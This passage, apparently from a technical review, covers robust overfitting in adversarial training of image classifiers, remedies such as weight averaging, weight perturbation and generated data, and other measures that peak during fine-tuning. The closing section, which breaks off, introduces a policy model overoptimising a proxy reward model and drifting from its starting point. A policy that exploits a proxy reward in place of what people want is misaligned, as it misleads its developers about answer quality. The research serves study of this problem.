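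This shows that lowering the adversarial loss can reduce robust accuracy, but it isn't a model of overfitting. The proof averages over the whole population of images, with no separate training set, so it can't produce a growing gap between training and test accuracy. It also compares the final solutions for different attack limits rather than following a single run over time. In real networks, robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising, and Wei and colleagues themselves use memorisation to explain this.

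### Why memorised robustness is easier to reach

Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, ask how a network can classify new images well and resist attacks on its training images, yet fail under attacks on new images. Their first answer is based on how large a network each ability requires.

They make three assumptions: input values are bounded, images of different classes are always more than twice the attack limit apart, and a network of moderate size can classify unaltered images accurately but not robustly. Given these, they construct a classifier that behaves as follows:

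$$f(x) = \begin{cases} y_i & \text{if } x \text{ is within the attack limit of training image } x_i \\ f_{\text{clean}}(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The classifier is perfectly robust on the training set because it gives the stored label anywhere within a protected zone around each training image. Elsewhere it uses the ordinary, fragile classifier. For N training images with D values each, a network can approximate this function with a number of extra parameters roughly proportional to N × D. But Li and Li prove that for some data meeting the same assumptions, any network that is robust on new images needs a number of parameters that grows exponentially with D.

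The exponential requirement is a worst case, and photographs may be much easier. The other bound gives a sufficient number of parameters, but real networks may need far fewer. For CIFAR-10, N × D is about 154 million, yet a ResNet-18 overfits with roughly 11 million parameters. The existence of a memorising solution also doesn't prove that training will find it.

Li and Li address that last problem with a second result, about the course of training. They divide each artificial image into patches. One patch contains a signal that indicates which of two classes the image belongs to, and the rest contain random noise. The attacker can change only the signal patch, but can erase almost all of the signal. A two-layer network then trains by gradient descent and goes through three stages:

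1. The network learns part of the true signal, quickly at first.
2. Learning of the signal almost stops, because the attacker removes most of what the network could gain from it.
3. The network memorises the noise in each training image, until it classifies all of them correctly under attack.

By the end of training, the network classifies almost all unaltered new images and attacked training images correctly, but its accuracy on attacked new images is at most about 50%, no better than guessing. In a simulation with 20 training images, the network reached 98.5% accuracy on unaltered test images, 100% on attacked training images and 17.5% on attacked test images.

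These results explain a gap between training and test robustness, which is what Li and Li mean by robust overfitting, but they don't show that test robustness rises and then falls. In Li and Li's three stages, the true signal levels off, and the theorem describes only the state at the end. The 2026 distillation model comes closer to showing a rise and fall, because memorised noise overwhelms a signal that had been effective.

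More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, also derive a gap without a decline. They assume that the labels contain some true randomness, with variance σ², and that the predictor's output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the input. If the attack can move an input by ρ and the average squared error on unaltered training data is R, then the difference between robust test loss and robust training loss is at least

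$$\sigma^2 - \left(\sqrt{R} + L\rho\right)^2$$

A predictor that fits its training labels more closely than their randomness allows must do worse on new data than on its training data. But this guaranteed gap shrinks as the attack gets stronger, while robust overfitting gets worse over the usual range of attack strengths, so the bound can't explain that trend.

### Which explanations are compatible?

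Most of these accounts can be true together. A low learning rate lets the network fit fine detail. The images left to fit at that point are those it couldn't classify robustly before, and it fits them by memorising patterns that mislead it on new images. At the same time, it relies less on shared features. The remaining disagreements are about whether high-loss or low-loss images cause the drop in robust accuracy, and whether the drop happens because the network gains misleading patterns or because it loses useful ones.

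Researchers could test whether the loss of shared features causes robust overfitting by training a network on two classes. A feature that both classes have can't help to tell them apart, so losing it should not reduce robust accuracy. If the network still showed robust overfitting, the loss of shared features could not be the whole explanation. Researchers could also penalise any fall in shared-feature use while leaving the network free to memorise. If robust accuracy still declined, the fall in shared features would look like an effect of robust overfitting rather than its cause.

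To find out which images matter, researchers could remove those that the network misclassifies under attack when robust accuracy peaks but has fitted by the end of training, then retrain. A control run would remove the same number of images at random. If only the targeted removal prevented the decline, and the reversed errors between classes also disappeared, then Wang and colleagues and Dong and colleagues would be describing the same process.

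### The SVHN case

In the runs on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, robust error rose before any cut in the learning rate. This is a problem for the claim that the cut itself upsets the balance. A modified claim, that a low learning rate is enough to upset it, would fit these runs and matches the threshold that Rice and colleagues suggested. Wang and colleagues move towards this claim when they explain why gradual schedules also lead to overfitting, but their experiments did not include SVHN.

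Li and Li's theory supports the modified claim. Their network trains at a constant learning rate and still memorises, and the proof requires that rate to be small.

The decline on SVHN is easier to explain by memorisation, because that explanation doesn't depend on a cut in the learning rate. Dong and colleagues trained on SVHN with a cosine schedule and a starting learning rate of 0.01, and robust accuracy fell 7.5 points from its best value. With softened labels, it fell 0.7 points. Yu and colleagues report a starting rate of 0.1 and a fall of 7.6 points. Their two methods of raising the loss on low-loss images reduced the fall to 2.0 and 2.6 points. On CIFAR-10 the same methods reduced it to less than a point, so fitting low-loss images may explain somewhat less of the decline on SVHN. Both groups lowered the learning rate during training, and the best and final scores don't show whether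 the decline began before the rate fell.

Memorisation alone doesn't explain why a CIFAR-10 network held at a learning rate of 0.1 stays stable for so long with the same hard images in its training set. Training on SVHN at constant rates of 0.1 and 0.01 would show whether the learning rate is the missing condition. If robust accuracy held steady at 0.1 but fell at 0.01, the low starting rate would explain the early decline. If it fell at both rates, the cause would have to be something about the SVHN data.

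## Can robust overfitting be prevented?

A remedy for robust overfitting may keep the final model almost as robust as the best checkpoint, or it may make the best checkpoint more robust. A method can do the first without the second if it restricts training so much that robustness never gets high enough to fall far.

### Standard remedies for overfitting

Rice and colleagues tested the usual remedies on a ResNet-18, training it on CIFAR-10 until it had converged:

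- An l1 penalty adds the total absolute size of the weights to the loss, which pushes many weights to zero.
- An l2 penalty, also called weight decay, adds the sum of the squared weights, which keeps them all small.
- Cutout blanks out a random patch of each training image.
- Mixup trains on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportion.
- Semi-supervised training adds unlabelled images (500,000 of them here) after an ordinary classifier has guessed their labels.

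For cutout, mixup and each of the penalties, the table shows the most successful of a range of strengths tested. The last row shows early stopping alone, with 1,000 held-out images used to pick the checkpoint.

| Remedy | Best robust error (%) | Final robust error (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 penalty | 48.6 | 53.0 | 4.4 |
| l2 penalty | 46.4 | 55.2 | 8.8 |
| Cutout | 46.7 | 48.8 | 2.1 |
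| Mixup | 46.3 | 49.1 | 2.8 |
| Semi-supervised data | 40.2 | 47.1 | 6.9 |
| Early stopping | 46.7 | 46.9 | 0.2 |

(The paper prints the l2 gap as 55.2, which repeats the final error by mistake.)

None of the remedies produced a final model better than the early-stopped one. Cutout and mixup left a fairly small gap between the best and final checkpoints, but the best error barely changed. The l1 penalty made even the best checkpoint worse. Stronger penalties could remove the overfitting, but they restricted the network so much that it was less robust overall.

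The extra images did lower the best error. Rice and colleagues attribute the 6.9-point gap in that run mainly to noise, because robust error still fluctuated after training had converged, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points over the last five epochs. The 40.2% figure probably overstates the benefit, because it is the lowest point of a noisy curve. But extra images do help. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), adding 500,000 unlabelled images raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.8% to 58.4%, under stronger attacks and with a validation set to choose the checkpoint.

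Small differences in training settings can outweigh the effect of a remedy. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) found that papers on adversarial training used inconsistent values for weight decay, batch size and the learning-rate schedule. A slightly different weight decay could lower robust accuracy by more than seven points. With a smaller weight decay, the network learned faster but overfitted more. A new method may therefore look better than others only because the others were trained with worse settings.

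### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network, whose weights are a running average of those in training. After each step, the program updates the averaged weights θ′ from the current weights θ:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

A decay rate τ of 0.999 gives an average over roughly the last thousand steps. Training continues from θ as usual, and researchers use θ′ only to evaluate the model.

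*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* reports that weight averaging raised robust accuracy by 1.41 points without extra images and by 0.73 points with them. The averaged network held its higher accuracy for about 25 epochs, so the exact checkpoint mattered less.

But averaging only postpones the decline. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) point out in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* that the running average gives older weights less and less influence. They used batches of 512, so a thousand steps covered only about ten epochs. After the learning-rate cut, overfitted weights made up a growing share of the average, and its robustness fell too.

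Averaging recent versions of the network may work like a vote among them, in which case it should help most when they are equally robust but make different mistakes. This idea prompted a second look at augmentation methods that earlier studies had dismissed. CutMix, which replaces part of one image with a piece of another, kept robust accuracy from falling during the run. Combined with averaging, it was 3.06 points more robust than the usual padding and cropping. Cutout didn't prevent overfitting, and it gained less from averaging. So augmentation can improve on early stopping, provided that the final model is an average.

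In *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues combined weight averaging with softer labels from a teacher network. This raised robust accuracy by 0.22 to 2.03 points and clean accuracy by 3.72 to 6.68 points across several datasets and training methods. The combination seems to need careful tuning. According to *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021), it did not consistently prevent overfitting when the averaging settings changed, whereas automatically tuning the teacher's labels kept the gap close to zero.

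### Flattening the loss surface

Another approach concerns how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the weights. Researchers call the loss surface flat where such changes barely affect the loss and sharp where they raise it steeply. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, found that the surface becomes much sharper during robust overfitting, so early stopping gives a flatter one.

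*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) introduces a method that trains for flatness directly, by attacking the weights as well as the images:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{\|v_l\| \le \gamma \|\theta_l\|} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_{\theta+v}(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here v is the change to the weights, and γ limits its size in each layer *l* to a fraction of the size of that layer's weights, usually 1% or less. At each step, the program attacks the images, then shifts the weights in the direction that most raises the loss on the whole batch. It computes the gradient at the shifted weights and applies it to the original ones. This adds about 8% to training time. The method plausibly works because a memorised detail of one image depends on precise weights, so a small shift destroys it, while a pattern that many images share survives.

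The table shows robust accuracy for a ResNet-18 with and without weight perturbation. The l-infinity limit is 8/255 and the l-2 limit is 128/255.

| Data and limit | Standard, best to final (%) | Gap (points) | Perturbed weights, best to final (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 52.79 to 44.44 | 8.35 | 55.39 to 54.73 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10, l-2 | 69.15 to 65.93 | 3.22 | 72.69 to 72.08 | 0.61 |
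| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 27.22 to 20.82 | 6.40 | 30.71 to 30.28 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-100, l-2 | 41.33 to 35.27 | 6.06 | 45.60 to 44.66 | 0.94 |
| SVHN, l-infinity | 53.36 to 44.49 | 8.87 | 59.12 to 55.87 | 3.25 |
| SVHN, l-2 | 66.87 to 65.03 | 1.84 | 72.57 to 67.73 | 4.84 |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, weight perturbation reduced the gap between peak and final accuracy to less than a point and raised the peak by 2.6 to 4.3 points. SVHN is again an exception. Under the l-2 limit, the gap grew from 1.84 to 4.84 points because weight perturbation raised both accuracies, but the peak more.

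A flatter surface isn't enough by itself to ensure high robustness. Among the methods compared in the paper, early stopping had the flattest surface but not the highest test robustness, because it ended training before the network had learned to resist attacks on many of its training images. Setting γ to 2% made the surface even flatter but lowered robustness.

### Training on generated images

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, nearly eliminated the decline on CIFAR-10 by adding data. They created new images with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture through a series of small steps. They trained this model only on the dataset's own 50,000 training images, so the method needed no outside images. Each epoch still used 50,000 images, however many they had generated. In their main comparison, 10,000 of these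 were originals and 40,000 were generated.

Without generated images, the best checkpoint of a 400-epoch run came at epoch 86. By the end, robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks, had fallen from 54.6% to 44.9%, and clean accuracy had fallen from 84.4% to 82.2%. With 20 million generated images, the best checkpoint came at epoch 370, and the final model was about as robust, at 63.8%. In longer runs, the best checkpoint also came near the end, and its robust accuracy was within 0.3 points of the final model's.

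With this much data, short runs underfitted, meaning the network still had more to learn when training stopped. Final robust accuracy was 63.8% after 400 epochs, 65.6% after 800 and 67.3% after 2,400, although the last 400 epochs added only about 0.1 points. Without generated images, doubling the run to 800 epochs did not help.

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of generated images in 400-epoch runs with smaller batches. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

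| Generated images | Best epoch | Robust accuracy, best to final (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.37 to 45.29 | −9.08 |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.71 to 48.85 | −6.86 |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85 to 53.42 | −5.43 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91 to 59.11 | −0.80 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76 to 62.77 | +0.01 |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.35 to 63.50 | +0.15 |
| 50 million | 395 | 64.53 to 64.51 | −0.02 |

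The decline disappeared at around 500,000 images. Beyond that, extra images added little, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the network's limited capacity.

These results fit the idea that robust overfitting comes from memorising individual images. In these runs, 70% of the training images were generated, so the network saw each generated image about 280 times if there were 50,000 of them and about 28 times if there were 500,000. Repetition isn't the whole explanation, because in the 2,400-epoch run with 20 million generated images, the network saw each original photograph about 480 times without becoming less robust. Without generated images, robustness peaked after fewer than 90 passes. The generated images seem to stop the network from memorising the original photographs too, perhaps because a detail that singles out one photograph leads to wrong answers on others.

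The learning-rate schedule probably doesn't explain the difference. Without generated images, the peak came at epoch 86 of 400 and epoch 88 of 800, even though the longer run stretched the same schedule over twice as many epochs. The experiments' standard settings also included weight averaging and slightly softened labels, which evidently weren't enough to prevent a fall of almost ten points.

Robust accuracy also depends on the quality of the generated images. It was 57.8% when the generator took five steps to make each image and 63.4% when it took 20. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset, a generator trained on the dataset's own images raised robust accuracy only from 21.6% to 23.4%, while one trained on the much larger ImageNet raised it to 31.3%. This suggests that generated images may not be a substitute for new photographs on harder problems.

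Another objection, raised in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023), is that enlarging the training set makes adversarial training computationally infeasible for larger datasets. Wang and colleagues kept the computation per epoch fixed, but their best results took 2,000 epochs or more, and they acknowledge that needing millions of images for a dataset as small as CIFAR-10 is inefficient.

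Other remedies help less once there is plenty of data. With a million generated images, CutMix and four other augmentation methods gave no improvement in robust accuracy over simple cropping and flipping. Weight averaging helped about half as much with extra data as without it. Weight perturbation improved a larger network's accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.4 points. For a network trained on extra images, the gain was only 0.5 points, and clean accuracy fell by 1.4 points. The remedies probably overlap in what they prevent.

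### Changing the attacker's objective

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, blame robust overfitting on the attacker's objective during training. The attacker is supposed to cause wrong answers, but PGD maximises the loss, and a higher loss doesn't always mean a wrong answer.

Suppose there are ten classes. For one altered image, the network gives every class a probability of about 10%, with the correct class slightly ahead, so its answer is right even though the loss is about 2.3. For another, it gives the correct class just under 50% and one wrong class just over 50%, so its answer is wrong with a loss of only about 0.7. An attack that maximises the loss will select the first image and miss the one that causes an error.

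BETA runs a separate attack towards each wrong class, raising that class's score relative to the correct one. It then keeps the most successful result. The network still trains by lowering the usual loss on the altered image. The attacker and the trainer now have different objectives, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

Robey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten-step attacks. Accuracy under PGD fell from 46.7% at the best checkpoint to 39.9% at the end with standard adversarial training, but only from 45.7% to 45.4% with BETA. They conclude that robust overfitting is an artefact of using the wrong attack objective.

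The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The experiments used only one dataset and one architecture, and BETA's best checkpoints were only comparable to those of other methods. The standard model was also weak. Rice and colleagues reached about 53% with the same kind of network and early stopping, well above BETA's final 45.4%. Under APGD, a stronger attack, the standard model declined by only 1.7 points, so the size of BETA's advantage depends heavily on which attack is used.

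Training against score differences can also make a network look more robust than it is. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, a network trained this way had 54.7% accuracy under PGD but 48.8% under stronger attacks. The ten-step version of BETA shows little sign of this problem. Its best checkpoint lost 1.4 points when the test changed from PGD to APGD, while the 20-step version lost 4.7. BETA also takes a lot of computation, because it needs nine attacks per image with ten classes and 999 with a thousand.

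The generated-data results also weaken the claim about causes. Wang and colleagues kept a conventional attack objective and still saw almost no decline, so the objective can't be enough on its own to cause robust overfitting. It may still contribute when data are scarce.

### What the remedies leave in place

The size of the decline depends on the data, the training objective and the schedule. Enough generated images nearly eliminated it on CIFAR-10, and weight perturbation reduced it to less than a percentage point without new images. Rice and colleagues found that training with a cyclic schedule of the right length could also end close to its peak robustness.

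A large difference between clean and robust accuracy remains. The best CIFAR-10 model that Wang and colleagues trained reached 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy, a difference of 22.6 points. In 2023, it topped RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. The previous leader among models trained without outside data had 88.74% and 66.11%. Better data raised both figures by about 4.5 points but left the difference at 22.6. On CIFAR-100, the difference was 32.6 points.

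Developers still have to balance clean accuracy against robust accuracy. In TRADES, the training method that Wang and colleagues used, a setting called β controls how much weight robustness gets. With a million generated images, raising β from 2 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 62.3% to 63.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 92.5% to 91.1%. Values of β above 5 reduced clean accuracy further without improving robust accuracy.

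## Which other measures peak before ordinary fine-tuning ends?

Robust overfitting appears in networks trained on adversarial examples, but several other measures of a model's reliability can peak partway through ordinary fine-tuning. They include accuracy on unfamiliar data, recall of known facts, accuracy on the group of people the model serves worst, and how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

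### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

Models usually do worse on out-of-distribution data, meaning data that differ from their training data. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet on CIFAR-10. After every epoch, they tested the classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that other researchers had built by the same procedure.

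Among finished models, accuracy on one test set predicts accuracy on the other very closely. Andreassen and colleagues therefore measured how far each checkpoint was above that trend, a quantity called effective robustness:

$$\rho = \text{acc}_{\text{out}} - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{in}})$$

Here β is the accuracy on the new test set that the trend predicts from accuracy on the original one. With the fitted values, a model that scores 90% on CIFAR-10 should score about 79.5% on CIFAR-10.1, and one that scores 95% should score about 88%. A checkpoint that scores 90% on CIFAR-10 and 82% on CIFAR-10.1 would therefore have an effective robustness of about 2.5 points.

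Effective robustness rose during fine-tuning, peaked, and gradually disappeared towards the end. Networks trained from random weights had almost none at any stage. Larger models pre-trained on JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million images, showed the same peak when fine-tuned on ImageNet.

However, accuracy on the new test sets kept rising even as the models lost their effective robustness, meaning their advantage over the trend. The final checkpoint was more accurate on both kinds of data than the one where effective robustness peaked, so stopping at the peak would make little sense.

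In 2022, Ananya Kumar and colleagues proposed feature distortion as one explanation for such losses. Fine-tuning usually starts with a new, random final layer on top of pretrained features. While that layer makes large errors, training changes the features beneath it to compensate. The changes suit images like those in the training set but leave the features of other images mostly as they were, so the final layer no longer fits those features. Kumar and colleagues suggested training the final layer first, then the whole network.

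This can't fully explain the results of Andreassen and colleagues. They found much the same pattern when they trained only the last layer, which leaves the features untouched. When they mixed ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning data, ImageNet accuracy stayed at 63%, compared with 39% without the mixing, but the models kept no more effective robustness. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) also found that out-of-distribution accuracy was lowest (61%) when only the last layer was trained and highest (73%) with full fine-tuning.

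In language models, plain accuracy on unfamiliar tasks can fall too. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model on a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the out-of-distribution test. Accuracy under the new rule rose until around checkpoint 140 and then fell. The loss on test games with the old rule kept falling, so validation data from the training task would not have revealed the decline.

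They then fine-tuned two Qwen models on Open-R1, a set of worked solutions to reasoning problems. The table compares the final checkpoint with the one that had the best average score on the unfamiliar benchmarks.

| Score | Qwen-2.5-7B, best to final | Qwen-2.5-3B, best to final |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average) | 59.7 to 62.5 | 48.5 to 51.0 |
| Unfamiliar benchmarks (average) | 55.3 to 51.1 | 46.4 to 42.0 |
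| Following instructions (IFEval) | 61.4 to 52.1 | 54.2 to 47.3 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 67.0 to 59.5 | 59.9 to 49.4 |

Jin and colleagues chose the best checkpoint using the same benchmarks, which exaggerates the gap somewhat. But both models lost more than seven points in truthfulness while gaining less than three in mathematics.

Longer training can also raise scores that fell at first. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B and two other models on long mathematical solutions for eight epochs. Scores on several unrelated benchmarks dipped early, then recovered to above their starting level. Earlier work had trained for only one epoch and concluded that such fine-tuning transfers poorly to other subjects. IFEval scores ended higher in this study but fell in Jin and colleagues' runs, so the benchmark alone doesn't determine how scores change during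 training.

### Facts the model already knew

Fine-tuning on new facts can make a language model give wrong answers about facts it knew before. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied this with Google's PaLM 2-S and short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. To find out what the model already knew, they asked it each question with ten sets of worked examples, each time taking the most likely answer and 16 random samples. They labelled a fact unknown if none of the answers was right.

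They then fine-tuned the model on an equal mix of known and unknown facts and tested it on separate questions. Test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. By epoch 50 it had learned all the examples, and test accuracy had fallen from 43.0% to 38.8%. When all the training facts were unknown, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.8% overall, and from 95.6% to 55.8% on test questions that the original model had reliably answered correctly.

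A simple linear formula fits their runs well (R² = 0.86):

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U$$

K and U are the known and unknown examples the model has learned so far, each as a share of the training set. With equal numbers of known and unknown examples, learning all the unknown ones should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points, which matches the measured fall. Removing the unknown examples barely changed accuracy at the peak but prevented most of the later decline. Replacing their answers with "I don't know" also helped. Accuracy on the questions the model answered was then 61.8% both at the peak and at epoch 50, although it answered slightly fewer questions at epoch 50.

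Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. The main experiment used 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% within two epochs, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts, and stopped falling once it had learned them. In a control run without unknown facts, accuracy stayed level.

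The two papers explain the decline differently. Gekhman and colleagues found that it extended to kinds of question absent from the training data, and suggested that the model learns a habit of giving answers it has no basis for. Kaplan and colleagues tested this with invented facts, some about places with realistic names and others about places labelled with random strings. A general habit should form in both cases, but the random strings caused almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts. With realistic names, forgetting grew sharply with the number of facts. They conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts that have similar internal representations. This is good evidence against a general habit, though the model could still learn one that applies only to realistic names.

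The decline is largely avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues trained a model for one epoch on known facts and froze a copy. They then added the new facts and penalized the model whenever its output probabilities moved away from the copy's. Accuracy on known facts fell by only about 2 points from its peak, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before. Training only the attention layers, which move information between words, also protected the old facts, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones.

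The effect was smaller with more realistic data. After fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset, accuracy on known facts was 79.5%. That was 7.4 points below the highest value in any of the compared runs, but only 2.6 points below its starting level.

### The worst-served group

A model can have high average accuracy while doing badly on a small group. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs that classifiers label as blond or not blond, only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men. A classifier that associates blond hair with women will mislabel many blond men. Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate.

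LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, studied common ways to correct for uneven classes. In their image dataset, pictures of people who aren't blond outnumber pictures of blond people by almost six to one. Developers can discard pictures from the larger class, show those from the smaller class more often (upsampling), or give them more weight in the loss (upweighting). They fine-tuned an image model for 20 epochs, about three times as many steps as usual. With either upsampling or upweighting, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training and ended no better than with no correction. The same happened to a language model learning to detect toxic comments.

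They attribute the collapse to overfitting on the rare group. If each upsampled epoch draws as many pictures as the training set contains, the model trains on each picture of a blond man about 67 times in 20 epochs, and on each picture of a person who isn't blond about 12 times. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) offers indirect support from a dataset of birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds. Disrupting a single neuron lowered training accuracy by 8.9 and 6.1 points on the two rare groups but barely changed it on the common ones. The network seems to store rare examples in a few neurons, but this result doesn't show when in the run that happens.

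Discarding data avoided the collapse on CelebA but hurt performance on the bird dataset, which has only 184 pictures of land birds over water. Cutting the land-bird class to match the smaller class leaves about 56 of those pictures. LaBonte and colleagues got better results on both the bird dataset and the toxic comments by discarding some of the larger class and then upsampling the smaller one.

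They note that carefully tuned early stopping also seems to reduce the collapse. But finding the right checkpoint is difficult because CelebA's validation set contains only 182 blond men. An accuracy of around 74% on that group has a standard error of about three points.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups a model's answers into bins by confidence:

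$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here N is the number of answers, |B_m| is the number in bin m, and acc and conf are the average accuracy and confidence in that bin.

*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tracked calibration error through training for image classifiers and language models. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, it was lowest at epoch 60 of 200 and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. Between an early and a later step of fine-tuning Llama3-8B on school science questions, calibration error rose from 2.8% to 6.3%, while accuracy rose from 93.0% to 93.4%, which is four more correct answers on a test of 1,000 questions. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose by 1.4 points and calibration error by 0.8.

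The ResNet-50's best epoch coincides with the first cut in its learning rate, as in many runs with robust overfitting. But a vision transformer and the language models also became overconfident, even though their learning rates changed smoothly. A likely reason is that the loss keeps falling as the model grows more confident in answers it already gets right, so training continues to raise confidence after accuracy has levelled off.

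Xie and colleagues reduced the problem by penalising the model for moving away from an early checkpoint's predictions, much as Kaplan and colleagues did for facts. They also added a second penalty based on the checkpoint's features. The ResNet-50's final calibration error fell from 3.4% to 0.5%, with no loss of accuracy.

Developers can also correct calibration after training. *Temperature scaling*, for example, divides all of a model's scores by one number chosen on held-out data, which changes its confidence but not its answers. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) therefore recommends choosing the epoch with the lowest refinement error, the part of the loss that such a correction can't remove, and calibrating afterwards. Xie and colleagues object that these corrections work poorly when the data change.

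For models that write free text, calibration may have no clear peak. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured several confidence scores after each of ten fine-tuning epochs. Their ability to separate good answers from bad ones could change sharply from one epoch to the next, and which score worked best depended on the number of epochs.

### Robustness that appears late

Some networks may become more robust if training continues long after they have fitted their data. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) trained networks on unaltered examples and regularly tested them with PGD attacks. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 began to resist the attacks after about 10,000 steps, and after 200,000 its accuracy under attack nearly matched its clean accuracy. Xie and colleagues' 200-epoch runs on the same dataset lasted only about 70,000 steps. In a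 small network trained on 1,000 handwritten digits, robustness also appeared after about 10,000 steps, or 2,000 epochs.

Humayun and colleagues explain this through the network's geometry. A network with simple on-off units divides the possible inputs into regions, and its output changes linearly within each one. Late in training, the borders between regions move away from the training examples and gather where the network switches from one class to another. A small change to an example is then less likely to move it across a border.

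The ResNet-18 result is large enough to warrant caution. Even the best adversarially trained model from Wang and colleagues had a 22.6-point gap between clean and robust accuracy, so an undefended network with almost no gap would be remarkable. Gradient masking may have kept PGD from finding damaging changes to the inputs.

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with the stronger AutoAttack in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*. Robustness still rose late in a digit classifier, a small text model and the language model Pythia 160M, so the effect seems real. But the attack limits were only 0.03, 0.01 and 0.001, and only 6.6% of the finished Pythia model's predictions stayed the same under attack.

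Fahradyan and colleagues link the change to massive activations, a few internal values that grow far larger than the rest. A unit with weights w and bias b has its border at a distance of |w·x + b| / ‖w‖ from an internal state x, so one very large value in x can push the state far from most borders. When they set the four largest values in the text model to zero, the share of predictions that survived an attack fell from 59.4% to 2.0%, compared with 57.3% when they zeroed four random values. But removing the largest values also cut ordinary accuracy from 63.5% to 26.0%, so some of the lost robustness may reflect general damage.

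Late robustness also depends on the architecture. Humayun and colleagues did not find it in networks with *batch normalisation*, a standard component of image classifiers that rescales internal values using the statistics of each batch.

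## Why does training against a reward model first help and then harm?

Developers often can't write a formula for a good answer, but people can usually choose the better of two answers. A reward model, usually a language model with an extra output, learns from such choices to give each answer a single score. Under the standard Bradley–Terry formula, if the reward model scores two answers r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

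$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Reinforcement learning then adjusts a second language model, called the policy, so that its answers score higher. The score is only an estimate and is least reliable for answers unlike those people compared. As training changes the policy, its answers become less like the ones the reward model learned from.

### Proxy reward, gold reward and distance

To follow this during a run, researchers need a more trusted score at every checkpoint, and collecting human judgements for each one would cost too much. Gao and colleagues replaced people with a larger reward model, which had 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. The policy trained on a smaller model's score, called the proxy reward. The larger model's score is called the gold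 reward.

The KL divergence between the policy and its starting point is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

π(y) is the probability that the trained policy gives to an answer y, π₀(y) is the probability under the starting model, and the average is over the trained policy's answers. KL starts at zero. At a KL of 3, the policy's answers are typically about 20 times as likely as they were before training.

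KL can measure how far one of these runs has progressed. When KL wasn't penalized, it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root, d, grew at a fairly steady rate. Unlike a step count, KL also reflects how much each step changed the policy. But it can't be used to compare different methods, because some increase KL far more than others for the same improvement.

### The two formulas

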